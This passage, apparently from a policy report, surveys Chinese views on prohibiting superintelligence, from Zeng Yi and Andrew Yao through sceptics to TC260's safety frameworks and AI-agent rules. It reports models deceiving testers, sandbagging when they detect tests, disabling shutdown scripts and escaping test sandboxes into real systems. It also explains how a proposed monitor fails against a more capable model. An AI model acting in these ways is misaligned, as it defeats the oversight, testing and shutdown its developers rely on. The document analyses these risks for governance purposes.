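Zeng does not need the first premise, which is the easiest to attack because nobody knows whether a machine can be conscious. FLI defines superintelligence by ability alone, and an unconscious system with the wrong goals could do as much damage as a conscious one.

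Zeng supports the second premise with the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. He expects it to fail for superintelligence. One likely reason is that people cannot usefully rate reasoning they do not understand. The premise describes only what scientists know now, so researchers may still find a better method, perhaps with the help of AI. It therefore supports waiting more strongly than it supports never building superintelligence.

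The third premise leaves a gap, because a system with no reason to protect people might also have no reason to harm them. Zeng partly filled this gap in a March 2024 interview that MIRI quotes. He said superintelligence "will see humans as humans see ants", and many people expect it to compete with humanity for resources. It could then harm people without hostility, as builders harm ants when they clear a construction site. The argument depends on whether a superintelligent system would seek much of what people need. Zeng treats this as a serious possibility but doesn't try to prove it.

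His conclusion is milder than FLI's. He wants the world to "slow down a bit" and lay a foundation for safety, but he doesn't set a level of ability at which developers must stop. He comes closer to a prohibition when he says countries with advanced AI have a special duty to prevent "the reckless development of superintelligence in the absence of rules". That would require rules before development, much as FLI's first condition requires scientific agreement. His argument does not include FLI's second condition, public consent.

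Zeng does not seem to want a permanent ban either, since he has described the character he thinks superintelligence should have. He hopes it will develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism of its own, which he thinks would be safer than rules imposed from outside.

Yet the ban could become permanent in practice if scientists insisted on mathematical proof before agreeing that superintelligence was safe. Zeng said at the World Peace Forum in Beijing in July 2026 that no one would ever build a mathematically safe AI, and that people should therefore never let AI make decisions for them. 华侨网's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), a report on an overseas Chinese news site, includes the remark. The Beijing red-lines statement, which he signed, also accepted rigorous tests and quantitative guarantees. Scientists could base a consensus on those, but they would first have to agree how much risk was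 acceptable.

### Andrew Yao on deception

Yao's best-known warning is about the evidence needed for any such consensus. In June 2025, he said, "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people," as MIRI quotes from the *South China Morning Post*. He also called for attention to "existential risks" from AI.

Suppose a laboratory tests a powerful model for a year and it never disobeys. If the model can recognise a test and has learned that disobedience leads to retraining, it might obey only during tests. More tests of the same kind would not settle the matter. Researchers would need other evidence, such as from inspecting the model's internal workings, before they could agree that a more capable successor would be controllable.

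In June, Yao predicted deception in models more intelligent than those of the time. A month later, he and the other Shanghai signatories gave a similar warning about existing systems. This later warning matters more for FLI's first condition than the distant prospect of a hostile superintelligence, because deception in existing systems makes today's safety results harder to trust. It does not by itself justify a prohibition, since a government persuaded by Yao could require inspections and let companies continue. Yao himself called for attention to the danger in June without proposing a ban, but endorsed one four months later by signing FLI's statement.

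### What a signature shows

The signatures could represent private opinion, opinion that the authorities tolerate, or a signal that the state wanted to send.

Yao's and Zhang's personal views are enough to explain why they signed, without a request from Beijing. Both had repeatedly signed IDAIS statements over the previous two years. Zhang and Zeng also signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk published by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Zhang would also be an odd choice to speak for the Chinese state, because he is a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a status for people who are not Chinese nationals.

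The interview with Zeng is harder to explain as a private matter, because the Party's newspaper arranged it. Eleven weeks after FLI launched the call, *People's Daily* printed the interview as 为何全球关注超级人工智能 ("Why the world is paying attention to artificial superintelligence"), in a column where the paper's commentators talk to a guest. The commentator, Peng Fei, first recalled the enthusiastic discussion of AGI in 2025, then turned to superintelligence. Zeng made a similar distinction, describing AGI as a tool with broad prospects. The editors evidently considered fear of superintelligence a suitable subject for Party readers, at least when paired with approval of AGI.

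Printing the interview committed them to little. An interview carries much less authority than an editorial, and Zeng endorsed official positions alongside his warning. He praised China's Global AI Governance Initiative, supported the UN's new AI bodies and called for an international institution to coordinate AI governance. He did not ask Beijing to restrict any Chinese company.

When *China Daily* ran the English excerpts in February, its editors added that the views "don't necessarily represent those of China Daily". The disclaimer is probably routine, so it is weak evidence of what the editors thought of Zeng. The newspaper attached the same sentence even to *Humans must retain control of AI's development* (2026), an interview with Li Meng, a former vice-minister of science and technology, about the smart economy, which the government was promoting at the time.

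Other institutions have also published or cited such views. Zeng co-led a report for the World Internet Conference, a forum organised by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's lead AI regulator. According to AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, the report warns of risks to "even human survival" and of loss of control as AI approaches superintelligence. The Fudan University report for the 2026 Shanghai conference cites the Chinese version of FLI's statement, and its listed advisers include an expert from the state electronics standards institute. On 1 October 2026 the website of *People's Daily* carried a *Science and Technology Daily* article, 科技日报's *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗* (2026) ("With frequent loss-of-control incidents, does AI development need to slow down?"). It opens with incidents at OpenAI, and the question is presumably easier to raise in China when the problems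 are at an American company.

All this fits well with the signatures being opinion that the state tolerated. There is much less evidence that they were a signal from the state, which had good opportunities to send one around the time of FLI's launch. AI Safety in China describes three official steps from that period, none of which involved a limit on superintelligence. Four weeks before the launch, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the UN Security Council that AI should remain under human control at all times. Six days after the launch, China revised its Cybersecurity Law, adding support for AI research, data and computing power, along with better risk monitoring. A few days later, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea, Xi promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization.

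Yao is well connected, and a defender of the signal theory could argue that governments sometimes let such scientists float an idea that officials can later disown. But Singer and colleagues describe him, Xue Lan and Fu Ying as "policy entrepreneurs", people who try to move their own ideas into policy, and trace Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. On that account, the scientists were trying to persuade the government. Xi's speech nine months after the launch suggests they may have had some success on loss of control, though not on superintelligence.

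## Chinese experts who doubt the danger or the remedy

Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, and Zeng Yi has argued for something close to a prohibition. Other Chinese scholars are unconvinced, for different reasons. Some consider superintelligence far off, or dismiss it as an advertising slogan. Others suspect that American safety policy protects an American lead in AI. A group of philosophers at Fudan University in Shanghai takes the danger seriously but expects containment to fail, and would prefer to negotiate with superintelligent systems.

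### Superintelligence as hype

In *超级智能是AI领域的新"话术"吗* (2026) ("Is superintelligence just another buzzword in AI?"), Wu Jing and Dong Yize of Nanjing Normal University argue that AI companies and some media have hyped superintelligence, a concept with a vague technical definition. They see the hype as a way to attract investment, stoke anxiety and control the narrative, while real risks go overlooked.

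The Fudan philosopher Yang Qingfeng answered this view in the same journal issue. Yang (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Resolution of Ontological Dilemmas*, accepts that the hype does harm but thinks that dwelling on it distracts from what superintelligence would mean for human existence. A more practical reply is that companies can exaggerate a real danger. Careful drafting can also reduce vagueness. For example, the Beijing red line on self-improvement never mentions superintelligence.

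Jiang Yuhao's doubts are economic. In September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents. Jiang responded in the Chinese policy journal *Cultural Aspect* that a new name would not resolve three paradoxes, which ChinaTechNews's *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) summarises:

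- **Productivity paradox:** companies have spent enormous sums on AI, but the gains have gone mainly to data centre operators and software developers, while productivity in other industries has stagnated.
- **Polanyi's paradox:** people know more than they can put into words. Current models can edit documents and summarise meetings, but Jiang thinks they cannot master the unwritten know-how that complex physical work requires.
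- **Innovation paradox:** a few technology monopolies control the scientific capital and use it to replace and monitor workers instead of helping them do more.

Jiang recommends open-source models, public computing infrastructure and tools designed around workers. The paradoxes concern AI's economic payoff, not superintelligence, but they could support a case against prioritizing a ceiling. The argument would be that AI is much less capable than its promoters claim, and that governments should first deal with the harm companies are already doing to workers.

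The first two paradoxes are weak evidence against self-improving AI. AI research happens mostly on computers, so a model could do much of it without a factory worker's know-how. The gains Jiang himself cites are in software development, which is the work a self-improvement loop would need.

The events of 2026 also do not fit the picture of AI as an office assistant. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen (2026) reports that Anthropic found four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Even Thorbecke (2026), a columnist who had tried to resist apocalyptic warnings about AI, responded to such incidents in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* by urging the United States and China to slow their race.

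The innovation paradox is harder to dismiss, because a ceiling on superintelligence would not help workers whose employers use today's AI to monitor them. But a ceiling would first restrict the most advanced developers, including the monopolies Jiang criticises. It would conflict with Jiang's support for open source only if a published model came close to the limit.

Whether a ceiling would distract from present harms depends partly on who enforces it. It might not divert enforcement staff, because the officials who check chatbots for forbidden content are not obvious candidates to inspect training runs. Political attention is scarcer than staff. According to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart. Superintelligence would therefore have to compete with social order for leaders' attention.

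### The Marxist argument

Wang Weiguang, a Marxist philosopher and a senior member of China's national political advisory body, offers a theoretical reason for calm. Cowhig (2026), in *Limitations of AI 'Intelligence' and Marxist Philosophy*, translates his essay, in which Wang argues as follows:

1. Human thought reflects social life and grows out of practice, history and culture.
2. AI has no social life or practice of its own, and no awareness of itself.
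3. AI can greatly surpass human thought and replace more and more of it, but is unlikely ever to replace it completely.
4. People were able to create AI, so they will surely be able to control it.

Wang's conclusion does not follow from the first two premises. A chess program has no social life and no self-awareness, yet it beats every human player. The third premise further weakens the argument, because supporters of a prohibition fear a system that greatly surpasses human thought, whether or not it is conscious.

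The argument depends on the assumption that people can control what they create. But people have created or introduced many things they could not control afterwards, such as invasive species released to kill pests. Wang could reply that a socialist state would govern AI better than a capitalist one, since he holds that social systems shape how AI develops. That might help with greedy companies, but it would not help engineers understand a system whose reasoning they cannot follow.

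Even if Wang is right, his argument shows only that a ceiling is unnecessary, not that it would do harm. Not everyone in Party circles shares his confidence. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that *Qiushi* warned in November that AI could threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion".

### Safety as a cover for rivalry

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, argues in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that American safety policy has become part of the contest with China. Xiao writes that Washington used to focus on ethical risks and algorithmic harms but now focuses on strategic competition and technological control. Talk of safety remains, but it is "increasingly fused with national security considerations".

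Xiao's example is distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It used to be a technical question of efficiency, but now that the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed, some American policymakers and companies describe distilled models as a threat because someone could use them for cyberattacks, disinformation or military purposes. In the article, which the South China Morning Post (2026) published in April, Xiao warns that leading developers could consolidate their advantage by controlling critical capabilities while everyone else faces growing restrictions.

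Xin Qiang, an America specialist at Fudan, told Chen that international AI governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages". In a recent example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, but only to the extent that American companies kept their lead over China. China's Foreign Ministry dismissed such talk as fearmongering.

Amodei's condition is good evidence for Xin's suspicion, but a company that wants to slow its rivals may still be right when it warns that nobody can control the next generation of AI. Its motive is a reason to check the warning rather than reject it. Xin seems to accept this, since he also worries that rivalry will leave the major powers without basic safeguards.

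Xiao doesn't reject the danger either. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026), she writes that both countries must avoid becoming joint contributors to "systemic, or even existential, risk". In a later article, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), she criticises Beijing for not publicly setting out a clear agenda for its renewed AI dialogue with Washington. To show that suspicion is mutual, she points out that China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude.

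Her colleague Sun Chenghao puts more weight on what the two countries share. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) lists loss of control over advanced AI among the risks that no country can manage alone. He suggests that the two governments see themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors.

Sun wants common ways of classifying and assessing risks, and Xiao wants shared testing methods, incident reports and emergency contact points, but neither proposes a ceiling. Sun considers a complete ban on AI unrealistic even in nuclear command systems, and would rather look for red lines that both sides can accept. This suggests Sun would probably be wary of a general prohibition on superintelligence too.

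### Negotiating with superintelligence

The Fudan report for the 2026 Shanghai conference offers the most developed alternative to a ceiling. Yang, Chen and colleagues object to containment, though they never explicitly argue against a prohibition. They write that people who caged a superintelligence would soon find the cage open, or find that the cage had itself become a superintelligence.

They also doubt the red lines and yellow lines that Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory promote. They think this method works for ordinary AI but fails for AGI and superintelligence, because nobody can estimate the probabilities and harm can grow gradually out of a relationship between a person and a machine. Their example is an American man who became emotionally attached to Google's Gemini chatbot and killed himself two months later. His father sued Google.

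The case shows that tests for dangerous abilities can miss serious harm. But Gemini was not superintelligent, so the case supports regulating chatbots more than it supports abandoning limits on future systems.

Yang and colleagues also object to treaties on the grounds that international law lacks enforcement powers and that, by the time governments agree on rules for a type of algorithm, developers have replaced it several times. Such rapid change is a serious problem for rules about particular products. A limit on AI capabilities would become outdated more slowly, although it would still need enforcement.

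In place of a cage, the authors propose a contract between people and machines that both sides can revise. Their technical design starts with a monitor that compares the AI with a reference model. For each word or word fragment of the input, the monitor calculates how badly each model predicted it, and adds up the differences:

friction = sum of (the AI's prediction error − the reference model's prediction error)

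If the AI's error exceeds the reference model's by 0.1 on each of 20 words, the friction is 2. Once the total passes a threshold people have set, the system stops and a second program looks for conflicting rules. For example, one rule might require a robot to break down a door to save someone inside, while another forbids damage to property. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so the program uses a logic with four values and marks the action as "both" required and forbidden. A small language model then writes a plain-language explanation of the conflict for a committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public. The committee's ruling becomes a new rule for the system.

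The paper calls for a monitor that catches at least 90% of conflicts and a committee that understands at least 95% of the explanations, but it reports no trial. One problem with the design is that the person behind the door may die while the committee deliberates. Another is that the monitor measures surprise rather than moral difficulty, so a cruel plan in familiar language might not trigger it. The most serious is that the reference model must predict at least as well as the AI it checks. If a superintelligence predicted better, the differences would turn negative and the alarm would never sound.

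Yang and colleagues also imagine a future in which a person who refuses all AI enhancement has the same vote on the contract as a superintelligence. They argue that an unequal contract would amount to a command, which people could not enforce against something far stronger than themselves. But people could not enforce an equal contract against it either. The superintelligence would have to value the agreement for its own sake, and nobody has worked out how to ensure that. Equal votes are also hard to reconcile with the official demand for human control, and a system able to copy itself might claim a vote for every copy.

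Yang had surveyed other routes a year earlier. Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, discusses four technical proposals:

| Proposal | How it would work | Yang's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| "Scientist AI" | Yoshua Bengio's proposed safer kind of AI | Many consider it too idealistic |
| Superalignment | Extend to superintelligence the methods that give today's AI human values | Logical foundation is solid, but the weak would have to defeat the strong |
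| Synthetic data | Feed models AI-generated data until their quality collapses, which would slow progress towards superintelligence | Controversial |
| Distillation | Use distilled data to weaken a superintelligence | No verdict |

He prefers a principle that treats people as ends. A superintelligence that followed it would shut down when people ordered it to, without trying to talk them out of it or copying itself elsewhere. The principle describes the desired behaviour well, but developers would still need a way to make the system adopt it and to check that it had.

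Some of these alternatives are close to a ceiling on AI capabilities. The synthetic data proposal, for example, would deliberately damage models to delay superintelligence. This has the same purpose as forbidding companies to build it, but is much harder to supervise.

The best reply to the Fudan argument is that a prohibition aims to prevent superintelligence from being built, whereas a cage is meant to hold one that already exists. If no cage would work, the case for not building superintelligence becomes stronger. The report itself retells an ancient Chinese story that favours early action, in which a ruler ignores his doctor's warnings until the disease has reached his marrow and is incurable. Rejecting a prohibition would require showing that somebody will build superintelligence whatever governments do, but the report mostly assumes this.

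Gu Chao and Zhao Tianyu of Peking University worry more about who would own superintelligence than about the technology itself. In *从巨机器到超级智能* (2026) ("From giant machines to superintelligence"), they argue that it would concentrate extreme power in a handful of technology monopolies. They call for political checks, including open-source audits and democratic governance. A ban on superintelligence could serve their aim by preventing anyone from gaining that power, provided enforcement did not give the same power to the inspectors.

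### If the same limit bound the United States

The rivalry objection would be much weaker if a limit applied equally to both countries, but an equal limit could be either a freeze at present levels or a common ceiling above them. Suppose the best American model scores 100 on some agreed measure and the best Chinese model scores 90. A freeze would preserve the American lead, which is what Xin opposes. A ceiling of 150 would let both countries reach 150, so the lead would disappear. A Chinese strategist who thought the United States was likely to reach superintelligence first might welcome such a ceiling.

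Some suspicion would remain even then, because an American company could keep a more capable model secret, and American controls on chip exports would make it harder for China to catch up if the agreement collapsed. These risks justify demanding inspections and perhaps changes to export policy, but they don't justify rejecting every limit.

A second country's signature would not refute the claim that superintelligence is hype, because it would not make the concept clearer or superintelligence any nearer. But the claim would matter somewhat less in practice. If nobody can build superintelligence, both countries would be giving up something they could never have had, and they would lose only the resources spent on inspections and some wasted attention. The same applies to Wang's belief that people will control AI anyway.

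The Fudan doubts about containment would also hold if Washington signed the rules, since its signature would not make a superintelligence easier to contain. But the Fudan pessimism about international law and the assumption that superintelligence must arrive would both be harder to defend if the two leading AI powers agreed to enforce a limit.

### How common these views are

The balance of Chinese expert opinion on limiting superintelligence is unknown. The scholars above chose to publish on the subject and the signatories chose to sign, so we can't infer from either group what a typical Chinese AI researcher thinks. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* profiles Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, whom its author picked partly because they were among the most vocal on safety. The poll that accompanied the call for a prohibition surveyed Americans.

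Broad descriptions of expert opinion can't replace a survey. Yang writes that scholars widely acknowledge AI's significance for human existence, but a scholar could agree and still think superintelligence is harmless or impossible. The blogger jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. A useful survey would include separate questions on whether superintelligence is possible, whether people could control it, and whether China should accept a ceiling if the United States does and if it doesn't.

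Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, finds that Chinese experts who worry about the danger have far less institutional authority than the country's security and industrial bureaucracies. In her account, the main Chinese debate is between political control and the speed of adoption, and developers worry more about breaking content rules than about AI reaching any future threshold of ability.

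## How Chinese regulators define loss of control

Chinese government bodies that outrank the worried experts have also warned about AI escaping control. Most of these warnings appear in the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, has published a version every September since 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls TC260 China's most influential AI standards body and describes the 2025 version as a standards roadmap.

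The committee had no agreed definition of loss of control (失控) to start from. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, found none in Chinese writing about AI. In ordinary usage, according to the glossary, controlling something means keeping it within bounds, which requires assessing it accurately and being able to correct it. Control can fail because a machine stops working as its rules or owners intend, as when a delivery robot drives into a pond, even though its owner can still switch it off. It can also fail because people can no longer manage the machine. A model that has copied itself to servers abroad is beyond its owner's reach even if it does nothing harmful there.

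TC260 has written about both kinds of failure. In 2026 it added a broader concern, that AI as a whole may develop faster than people can foresee or steer. Putting an off switch in every product would not address this concern, but limiting how capable AI can become might.

### From a future scenario to reported incidents

TC260 released version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024 to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, TC260 could not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control. The passage on loss of control was brief and did not explain how one step would lead to the next. It also included self-awareness, which nobody knows how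 to measure and which a dangerous system might not need.

Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) reports that research organisations and leading companies helped the government draft it. The scenario now began with a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, after which AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. Such a leap would be hard to regulate because officials who tighten safeguards as models improve need to notice each improvement in time. If a model's abilities jump between two tests, it will still have safeguards meant for a weaker model.

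TC260 also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". The Straits Times reports that an expert commentary later published on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival and development, and referred to AI "breaking loose". The commentary has less authority than the framework, but it is evidence of how seriously people around the regulator take the danger.

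TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. The state news agency's release notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names two bodies that helped draft it, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has the clearest passage on self-improving AI in the series. In the English text that MIRI quotes, the preface says AI "has demonstrated a self-accelerating trend" of learning, optimisation and recursive self-improvement. It adds that whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed human foresight and control "demands attention and vigilance".

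TC260 describes the acceleration as already visible, whereas a leap would be a surprise. Visible acceleration is easier to monitor, for instance by recording how much of each new model's development AI carried out. But the sentence ends with a call for vigilance, and the preface contains no instruction for developers to slow the process or keep people involved in it.

The list of model risks in version 3.0 is more concrete. To finish a task, TC260 warns, a model may break rules, take system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. A box in the text gives three examples from industry reports:

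- Some models refused to shut down when told to, and altered or disabled the shutdown script so that they could continue working.
- Some models noticed that they were in a test, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done.
- Models broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems to raise their test scores.

TC260 does not name the companies, but the last example closely resembles the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, by OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test. None of the examples requires self-awareness or a desire for power. A model that is only optimizing for a high score can cause the same trouble, and engineers can test for this behavior. TC260 adds that such conduct casts doubt on safety testing. This is already a partial loss of control by the Tsinghua glossary's account, because people can no longer assess the system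 accurately.

The committee then applies the point to cyberattacks, saying that an agent with a legitimate goal may form the intention to attack on its own and carry the attack out. In serious cases, this could cause widespread security incidents without warning. TC260 blames weak limits on the model's behaviour, weak isolation and weak real-time monitoring. A company can fix all three without making the model less capable.

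The list also shows how broadly Chinese regulators interpret 安全. It includes the risk that "individual countries" will use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software, which appears in the same document as the risk that a model will hide its abilities.

### Who is supposed to act

| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger described | Future AI gains resources, copies itself and seeks power | A sudden leap in intelligence comes first | Self-improvement is speeding up; some models already deceive testers or resist shutdown |
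| Main measures | Emergency controls in key sectors; registration of the most powerful systems | Principles for trustworthy AI; safety management over the whole life cycle | Risk grading; repeated testing; a separate risk framework for agents |
| Who acts | Developers, service providers, users and government | Those responsible at each stage of the life cycle | Companies first, with government, industry bodies and outside assessors |

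In version 1.0, most of the measures relevant to loss of control applied to organisations' use of AI. Government departments, operators of critical infrastructure and others whose systems affect public safety were to have effective emergency controls. Users in key sectors were to avoid relying entirely on AI for decisions, and to be able to switch quickly to people or older systems after an accident. These precautions would help a hospital whose diagnostic program fails, but do little about a model copying itself to outside servers. SESEC, a European standards project, provides the full English text as *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024).

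Jiang (2025) writes in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* that version 2.0 moved from a static list of risks to governing AI over its full life cycle. This matters for self-improvement because the life cycle includes development, which a rule on use comes too late to affect.

Version 3.0 gives companies the main responsibility. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state broadcaster's explainer, reports that they must build safety requirements into every step from design to withdrawal. Government departments focus on rules, standards, monitoring and evaluation, while industry bodies share incident reports and draft their own standards. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes three layers of testing: companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators re-examine and spot-check them.

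Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, told the broadcaster that China still needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' guardrails. He did not mention testing for self-improvement, which is harder than any of these because the tester would have to measure what a model contributes to its successor, and most of the evidence is in the company's own records.

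### Whether any version caps capability

TC260's frameworks are not binding, so no version of the framework makes it illegal to train a powerful model. Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that regulators may still use version 3.0 as a benchmark when supervising AI products, so a sensible company would pay attention to it.

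TC260's version 1.0 does not advise developers to stop at any level of ability. Its closest recommendation is that the authorities register systems whose computing power and reasoning ability pass a certain threshold, and require that they be protected throughout their life cycle. The scientists at Ditchley had asked for something similar a year earlier. TC260 did not set the threshold, and registering a model would not have prevented a company from training a better one.

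The new passages in version 2.0 do not set a limit either. The passage on the leap describes a danger and the principle states an aim, but neither identifies an ability that a model should not gain.

Version 3.0 supports continued development. In its principles, TC260 calls promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and asks for tolerance towards AI research, with supervised trial environments where developers can make mistakes and correct them. It grades a system's risk by its level of intelligence, its setting and the scale of its use, and a higher grade leads to stronger precautions. Neither the principles nor the list of model risks includes a point at which training should stop.

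A limit on capability in the framework's guidelines for developers would still be only advice, and outside readers would very probably have noticed it. MIRI cites version 3.0 in its collection of hopeful statements for the warning about self-improvement and the examples of disobedience and deception, but not for any limit on capability.

The most plausible reason Chinese regulators prefer tests, alarms and emergency plans to a cap on AI capabilities is that they think they can manage the danger. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as largely seeing AI as powerful but governable, a view they could hold while still taking warnings about loss of control seriously.

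Version 3.0 leaves room for something stricter. TC260 calls for active study of agreed rules on catastrophic AI risks and for timely measures against dangers to human survival. Those rules could include a ceiling, but they could equally consist of more testing.

### The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents

Four months before version 3.0, the CAC and other government bodies issued guidelines on AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Cowhig translates the title as "Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of AI Agents", so the aim was to promote the use of agents as well as control them.

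According to The Straits Times, developers must improve their ability to discover, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent. Suppose a hospital tells an agent to reduce the cost of supplies, and it starts cancelling orders for surgical gloves. The agent's developer would need a monitor that detects the unusual cancellations, and ways to pause the agent, cut off its access to the ordering system and restore the lost orders. Recovery is the hardest of the four, since a supplier may already have sold the gloves to someone else.

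The document lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities. Given the other risks listed, the phrase seems to refer more to an agent malfunctioning at work, like the robot in the pond, than to AI competing with humanity for power.

Users should also keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. This helps protect the hospital, because the manager can overrule the agent and has good reason to. The protection is much weaker when an AI company uses an agent to improve its own models. The company is then both developer and user, so the person with the final say works for the company that wants the better model.

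It is also unclear how strictly officials will enforce these duties. Reuters writes that the guidelines "require" them, but Chinese authorities generally use "opinions" to set policy and leave penalties to laws and regulations.

### Rules that already let the state stop a model

Regulators have binding powers over AI that reaches the public. Under the interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a provider whose service can influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC. In practice the filing works like a licence, because a public chatbot cannot properly launch until the authorities accept it. Regulators can order a provider to suspend its service if it breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, or if the case is serious.

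The assessment mostly concerns content. Under TC260's 2024 basic security requirements, a provider must test its model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and may refuse at most 5% of those it should answer. A model can fail for discussing forbidden political subjects, but the test doesn't measure capability, so a model that could design its own successor could easily pass.

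More rules about what users encounter have followed. Interim measures on AI services that imitate human interaction took effect in July 2026, according to a Chinese industry digest from that week.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, covers more organisations, but its new article on AI does not require a licence to train AI models. The law's older provisions may matter more in an emergency. They impose security duties on anyone who owns or runs a network, including a private one, and allow the authorities, with the State Council's approval, to restrict communications in a particular area to deal with a major incident. Separate CAC rules require most network operators to report serious incidents within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one hour.

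China's national emergency plan, revised in early 2025, also mentions AI safety. But preparations for AI emergencies seem incomplete, since TC260 still calls in Version 3.0 for building a system of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, the same list Xi gave in Shanghai two months earlier.

A general AI law could cover development as well as release, but progress on one has been slow. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law, but the 2025 plan dropped it in favour of broader work on "healthy development". In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting that China was accelerating its research into legislation. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observes that the CAC did not rush to issue further binding rules after those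 on generative AI, and has instead kept its influence through TC260's yearly frameworks. This approach suits a fast-moving technology, but companies may legally ignore the frameworks' warnings about self-improvement.

### A model that nobody releases

Suppose a Chinese company uses its best model to do most of the research for its next one. It keeps the best model in-house and sells a weaker one as a chatbot.

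Before launching the chatbot, the company assesses it, tests its answers and files with the CAC. If officials are not satisfied with the results, the company has to delay the launch. These requirements do not apply to the stronger model, because the 2023 measures expressly exclude companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The company does not have to file the stronger model or tell anyone how capable it is. It can use that model for a year, transfer some of its abilities to the chatbot, and file only the chatbot.

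The frameworks cover development inside a company, but they are voluntary. Their method of grading risk, which considers intelligence, scale of use and setting, could also underrate this model. It would score high on intelligence, but only a few dozen engineers use it, and they work in an office rather than a power station or hospital. If officials gave most weight to scale of use, a model that could start a self-improvement loop might receive a lower grade than a widely used shopping assistant.

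One binding rule applies during research. Since December 2023, China's trial measures on science ethics have required outside experts to re-examine certain projects, including those developing highly autonomous decision systems for settings that pose safety or health risks. A strict official might apply this rule to the company's model. The company would answer that its model writes code for other models and makes no decisions about health or safety, and under the current wording that argument might well succeed. Even if it failed, the reviewers would be judging a single project, and no rule would require them to reject a model above a certain level of ability.

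The state's powers become much stronger if the model breaks out and enters another company's network. The company would then have to report the incident, and the authorities could investigate and order it to disconnect the model. But this depends on the company noticing, and TC260's examples include models that conceal what they have done.

Outside testing would be one way to find out earlier. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards let developers commission third-party safety assessments and allow for audits of open models by outside researchers. Anthropic has proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, but China has not. Researchers can therefore examine models they can obtain. The British AI Security Institute did this with Moonshot's Kimi K3, which got past the limits of its testing environment in August 2026. Nobody outside the company could run that test on a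 model kept in-house.

The registration that TC260 recommended in 2024 would narrow the gap if it became law, because it depended on computing power and reasoning ability as well as on where people use a system. A more ambitious proposal appeared in July 2026 in *当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI starts building itself"), an essay from the business newspaper *Economic Observer*. It divides AI's role in research into five levels:

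| What the AI does | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Assists with ordinary research | No extra restriction |
| Optimises automatically towards a fixed goal | Isolation and records of its work |
| Forms its own hypotheses and changes a model's structure | Limited resources and compulsory outside testing |
| Carries out most of the research process | Special licence and continuous audit |
| Completes the whole self-improvement loop | No unsupervised development; international evaluation of every experiment |

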